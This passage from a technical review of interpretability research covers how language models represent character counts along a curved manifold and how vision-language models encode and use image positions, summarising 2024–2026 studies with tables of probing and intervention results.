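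Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for curves in general in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* A few features can jointly span a whole curve, or many features can each cover a short stretch. They found that SAEs in practice mix the two, dividing some stretches too finely and covering others with several redundant features. In their artificial data, the outcome depended on how many features the SAE allowed to be active at once.

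Haiku's features look more stable than that, because three dictionaries of different sizes gave very similar ranges. But some features also depend on line width. For example, three fire at around 20 to 45 characters, one in lines of any width, one mainly in wide lines and one mainly near the end of a line. The ten features therefore describe the curve usefully, but there is little reason to treat them as the model's own basic units.

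### Replications in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same representation in models that anyone can download. It used 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters and fitted a linear regression at every layer to predict the character count.

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best R² | Layer | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
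| GPT-2 small | 12–20% across all GPT-2 sizes | 0.36 | 6 | 78.8% |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 | 93.9% |

The stronger models have smooth, ordered curves, and SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B contain features that peak at particular counts. The count is easiest to read somewhat later in the network than in Haiku, and never in the first two layers. GPT-2 has a neat helix for token positions but is the worst at counting characters. Size doesn't explain this, because the largest GPT-2 does far worse than the smaller of the two Pythia models in the table. T-Tech suspects that the training text matters more, particularly how much formatted text it contains.

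In three of the models, the curve makes one full turn about every 155 characters, close to the line width of 150. That match may be an artefact. Principal component analysis tends to produce waves that get longer as the range analysed grows, and T-Tech used only one line width.

T-Tech didn't alter the representation, so its results can't show that the models use it. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They also found a helix at layer 5, with 96.8% of the variance in three components. Removing those components sharply increased the error in where the model broke lines, while removing three random directions had little or no effect.

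They then fine-tuned the model in two ways, on lines of up to 150 characters, and tested it on widths up to 300. Training it to predict line breaks reduced its average error from 13.5 to 4.6 characters. Training it only to make its hidden states follow an ideal helix, with no reward for correct predictions, reduced the error to 7.3. But copying just the improved helix coordinates from either fine-tuned model into the original reduced the error only to 12.9. The original model needs its helix, but a cleaner helix alone makes it only slightly more accurate, so both kinds of training must also have changed something outside the helix's three dimensions.

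It is less clear how far the pattern extends to other things a model must count. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. For bracket depth and table columns, one component holds more than 90% of the variance between averages. Indentation takes two or three components, and the size of numbers takes four or five, with no clear order along them.

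The result for brackets is weaker than it looks. In the smaller Gemma model, the average hidden states for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical and only depth 0 is clearly different, so the main component may mostly separate text outside brackets from text inside them. The bracket probes also score at least 99% on their training data but only 53 to 57% on new data. Bassi and Tomar found that probes failed after they replaced the relevant directions, but they didn't check whether the models' predictions changed.

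## Image positions inside vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a question and answers in text. These models often get simple spatial questions wrong, such as whether a cup is to the left of a plate. This may happen because information about position is missing from the first of the model's stages, is lost before the last, or reaches the last but isn't used.

### From patch to sequence

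A vision-language model first passes the image through a vision encoder, usually a ViT, whose hidden state for each patch may carry the patch's row and column. A small network called the projector then converts these hidden states to the width of the language model. Some projectors first merge each 2 by 2 block of patches into one token. The language model places the resulting image tokens among its word tokens and gives each one a position in the sequence.

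The simplest scheme numbers the image tokens in reading order. On a 14 by 14 grid with rows and columns counted from 0, the token in row r and column c gets the number 14r + c, so the token in row 5, column 8 is number 78.

| From | To | Offset in reading order | Row and column offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 5, column 8 | Right neighbour | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Row 5, column 8 | Neighbour below | 14 | 1 and 0 |
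| Row 5, column 8 | Lower-left neighbour | 13 | 1 and −1 |
| Row 5, column 13 | Row 6, column 0 | 1 | 1 and −13 |

An offset of 1 usually means "immediately to the right", but at the end of a row it points to the opposite edge of the image. An offset of 14 means "directly below" only if the grid is 14 tokens wide. Some models do not correct for this, according to *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), while others mark the end of each row with an extra token or cut the image into fixed-size tiles.

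Qwen2-VL, an open VLM from Alibaba, introduced multimodal rotary encoding (M-RoPE), which gives each token separate numbers for time, row and column. As *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) sets out, the scheme divides each query and key into three parts and rotates each part by one of these numbers. The attention score is then a sum of three terms:

score(a, b) = s_time(t_b − t_a) + s_row(h_b − h_a) + s_col(w_b − w_a).

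All tokens in an image share the same time number, so only their row and column offsets distinguish their relative positions. Each word has equal time, row and column numbers, which makes the scheme the same as ordinary rotary encoding for text. Text after an image starts one above the largest number used so far. If four words numbered 0 to 3 come before a 14 by 14 image, the image's rows and columns run from 4 to 17 and the next word is number 18. If the image's tokens were numbered one by one in reading order, that word would be number 200.

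The original version restores columns less well than the formula suggests. *GIRAFFE* (2024) gives the split between time, row and column as 2:3:3, so in a head with 64 rotation planes, columns get the 24 slowest. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Enhao Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that these planes turn by at most 0.000178 radians per column in Qwen2.5-VL, the next version. Across 14 columns, that adds up to about 0.002 radians, which hardly changes a score. Qwen3-VL instead spreads all three axes over fast and slow planes. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the change was made because of poor results on long videos.

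### Shuffling the image tokens

If the language model relies on its own numbering of the image tokens, shuffling them should ruin its spatial answers. *Beyond Semantics* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on LLaVA-1.5, an older open VLM that numbers its 576 image tokens in reading order. The researchers shuffled the tokens after the projector, so each token kept any position information the encoder had added. They also retrained the model with two changes, described below.

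| Test | Original | Tokens shuffled | Image vectors rescaled | Rescaled, with middle-layer features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, general questions | 78.2% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| POPE, whether an object is present | 87.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| GQA, objects and relations | 61.4% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 62.5% |
| CV-Bench 2D, counting and relations | 56.6% | 56.3% | 59.9% | 58.7% |
| Synthetic shapes | 56.6% | Not given | 59.3% | 64.8% |

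Shuffling the image tokens lowers benchmark scores by at most 2.7 points, and Qi and colleagues conclude that the model treats an image largely as a "bag of tokens". But another of their experiments shows that the benchmarks barely test layout. They averaged the 576 tokens into fewer and fewer, retraining the model each time, and even with a single token the largest drop was 8.5%. Enhao Cui and colleagues cite a result showing that shuffling the tokens sharply lowers LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on a synthetic test that models can't solve by guessing from the kinds of objects shown.

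Qi and colleagues blame the lengths of the image vectors, which are roughly 10 to 1,000 after the projector, compared with 0.3 to 1 for word vectors. They argue that vectors this long would dominate attention, so the model learns to scale down its attention to the image, which also weakens the effect of the rotations. However, LLaVA's language model rescales every hidden state before attention, so a long vector doesn't necessarily produce a long query or key.

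Their fix shortens the image vectors to match the length of the word vectors. This alone raises accuracy by 2.7 points on 3,000 questions about synthetic shapes, but accuracy on questions about the relative position of two shapes falls from 34.4% to 32.8%. Adding features from the encoder's middle layers brings the total gain to 8.2 points. These features probably help by supplying more spatial detail, which doesn't require the language model to use its own position numbers any better. The experiment therefore only modestly supports the explanation based on vector length.

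### Changing the encoder

If the encoder is the weak point, a different one might help. In *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 with four encoders. CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2 learn mainly by matching images with captions, while AIMv2 learns to generate image patches and text. They trained each version with and without two-dimensional rotary encoding in the encoder's attention. The table gives the change in score, in points, from adding the rotary encoding.

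| Test | CLIP | SigLIP | SigLIP2 | AIMv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP, image pairs that CLIP confuses | −6.4 | +7.4 | +5.3 | +4.7 |
| CV-Bench 2D | −4.7 | +1.3 | −2.7 | −3.4 |
| TallyQA, counting | −5.3 | −5.6 | −3.8 | −2.0 |
| GQA | +1.2 | +12.8 | +10.6 | −0.2 |
| VSR, spatial relations | +1.4 | +2.8 | +3.8 | +4.1 |
| TopViewRS, maps seen from above | −10.1 | −5.4 | −4.1 | −0.1 |
| CountBenchQA, counting | −17.8 | −9.8 | −13.0 | −2.0 |

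Scores improve in only 11 of the 28 comparisons. VSR, the most direct test of spatial relations, improves with every encoder, but the best of these models answers only 60% of its true-or-false questions correctly. The choice of encoder can affect scores more than the rotations do. Replacing CLIP with AIMv2 raises the CountBenchQA score from 46.8% to 73.9%, though that benchmark tests counting.

Alam and colleagues call the effect of the rotations mixed, but they give no error margins. Adding rotations to an encoder that learned without them disturbs its attention, which could explain some of the drops in score. The scores also can't show whether the encoder's output lacked position information or the language model failed to use it.

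### Binding an object to its place

To answer a question about a dog, the language model has to connect the word "dog" with a place in the image. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this connection in the word's hidden state. They placed objects in each cell of a 4 by 4 grid and asked questions such as "Is there a dog?". For each object, they took the word's hidden state for each cell and subtracted its average over all 16 cells. They then averaged these differences over many objects to get one "spatial ID" per cell.

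For example, suppose the hidden state has one dimension and the grid has two cells. The word "dog" has the value 2 when the dog is on the left and 6 when it is on the right. For "cat", the values are 10 and 14. Subtracting each word's average gives −2 for left and +2 for right in both cases. In real models, the IDs form an approximate grid in the middle layers.

Kang and colleagues also copied hidden states from a run on a mirrored image into a run on the original. Copying the image tokens changes left-right answers only in early layers, copying all the text tokens changes them only in later layers, and copying just the object words changes them only in a narrow band of layers in between. This suggests that the model moves location information from the image to the object's word and then processes it there.

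They tested the IDs directly in 11 models, using photographs, by subtracting an object's ID and adding the ID for the mirrored position. This reversed a median of 64.6% of the models' preferences between the right answer and its opposite. Random vectors of the same length reversed 29.5%, so part of the effect is just disruption. Their steering formula makes each ID five times as long as the hidden state it edits, which probably produces states far from any natural one.

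To compare the positions of two objects, a model must know both locations and keep track of which object the question is about. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) separates these two steps in LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral-12B by copying hidden states between runs. The image tokens carry most of the change when the objects trade places in the image, while the change comes from the words of the question when the question reverses the objects. A model could therefore locate both objects correctly and still answer for the wrong one.

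### The encoder's position signal wins

The language model could get an object's location from information the encoder added to the image tokens or from the tokens' positions in its input sequence. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Kelly Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compares these two sources in five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families, mostly using images of three coloured squares in a row.

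Linear probes on the image tokens just after the projector almost perfectly identify whether an object is first, second or third in the row. The probes also work on background tokens, which form strips lined up with the objects. The projector therefore preserves position, at least at this coarse level.

In one example, the squares are red, green and blue from left to right, and the question asks which colour is to the left of green. In a second image, the red and blue squares are swapped. Kelly Cui and colleagues took the tokens for the strip around the second image's red square, which is on the right, and put them in the left-hand places of the first image's sequence. They put the tokens for the strip around the second image's blue square in the right-hand places. Red still comes first in the sequence, but its vectors now carry the encoder's signal for "right", and the model's answer changes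 from red to blue. Moving only the squares' own tokens, without the background strips, doesn't reliably change the answer.

The language model can also compute the order of the squares, though less accurately. Kelly Cui and colleagues replaced each square's encoding with that of a square encoded alone in the centre, and the background's encoding with that of an empty image. Accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above chance. Copying the squares' hidden states in middle layers then changed the answers, so the language model had computed an order itself.

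They also tried to strengthen the encoder's signal in natural photographs by adding the probes' directions to every image token. Accuracy rose from 53% to 72% in Gemma 3 4B and from 60% to 82% in Qwen2-VL 2B. Random directions raised it only to 57% and 65%. These figures come from choosing the strength of the added directions separately for each question, but the gains persist when the strength is chosen on other data.

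Kelly Cui and colleagues conclude that the encoder's signal for order also dominates in natural images. Their edit does correct errors, but it is less certain why. As their formula is written, it adds the same vector to every token, so the differences between left and right tokens stay the same. A direction trained on horizontal order also corrects almost as many vertical errors (33%) as one trained on vertical order (35%). They see this as a sign of a shared code for order, but the edit may help in some less specific way.

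### Missing, lost or unused

At least three faults could explain poor spatial answers, and they require different tests. The last column shows whether the answer changes when an experimenter edits only the encoder's position signal.

| State of position | Probe on encoder output | Probe after projector | Edit changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from the encoder | Fails | Fails | No |
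| Lost in the projector | Succeeds | Fails | No |
| Present but unused | Succeeds | Succeeds | No |
| Present and used | Succeeds | Succeeds | Yes |

The probes need to predict exact rows and columns, because a test with three positions could miss a loss of finer detail in the projector. They also need the patch shuffling control.

Enhao Cui and colleagues ran the experiment in the last column. They left every pixel in place and mirrored only the encoder's column numbers, so that on a grid 14 patches wide, a patch in column 2 gets the number 11. For comparison, they mirrored the language model's column numbers or the order of its image tokens. The table gives the share of left-right answers on CV-Bench that changed, counting only questions the model answers correctly for both the original and the flipped image.

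| What is mirrored | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen3-VL 4B | InternVL3 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's column positions | 95.4% | 93.9% | 88.5% |
| Language model's column numbers | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Order of the image tokens | 2.9% (all questions) | 0.3% | 2.0% |

These models use position information from the encoder. The second row is weak evidence about Qwen2.5-VL, because its column planes barely rotate. It is stronger evidence about InternVL3, which numbers its tokens in reading order, so the edit changes its angles substantially. Removing the encoder's column signal lowers left-right accuracy to about 50% in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 2B, so the language model's backup position information does little to compensate.

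When a test has only two possible answers, any disturbance that changes the answer can look like a reversal. Enhao Cui and colleagues therefore also scrambled the columns at random. Scrambles that reversed the order of the two objects changed the answer 19 to 31 percentage points more often than scrambles that kept it, but scrambles that kept the order also changed many answers. On a second test with four options (left, right, on and under), mirroring the encoder's columns changed nearly every answer. It swapped left and right in 72% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 91% for Qwen3-VL and 95% for InternVL3.

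The language model does use token order when the encoder can't supply the whole layout. When InternVL3 2B receives an image as two separately encoded halves, swapping the halves lowers its accuracy. Each half has its own column numbering, so only the token order shows which half is on the left.

The mirroring results mainly explain correct answers. To study wrong answers, Kang and colleagues compared the IDs in two older models with the objects' true locations. The IDs tended to be wrong when the answers were wrong, so the language model was reasoning correctly from a wrong location. Blurring parts of the image suggested that the errors came from poor object detection by the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 and from the transfer from image to text in Llama 3.2. Kang and colleagues call this diagnosis preliminary.

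In most of their remaining errors, the newer models instead give the same relation whichever object the question asks about. For example, a model may answer "left" both when asked where the cup is relative to the plate and when asked where the plate is relative to the cup. It can make this error even if it has located both objects.

Swapping components between models is another way to find the fault. SpatialLadder is a version of Qwen2.5-VL 3B with extra training on spatial tasks. Enhao Cui and colleagues combined its language model with the original encoder and got the full improvement on CV-Bench's spatial questions. Combining SpatialLadder's encoder with the original language model gave accuracy 4.1 points lower than the original model's. For those questions, the original encoder already supplied enough information about position, and the extra training taught the language model to use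 it better.
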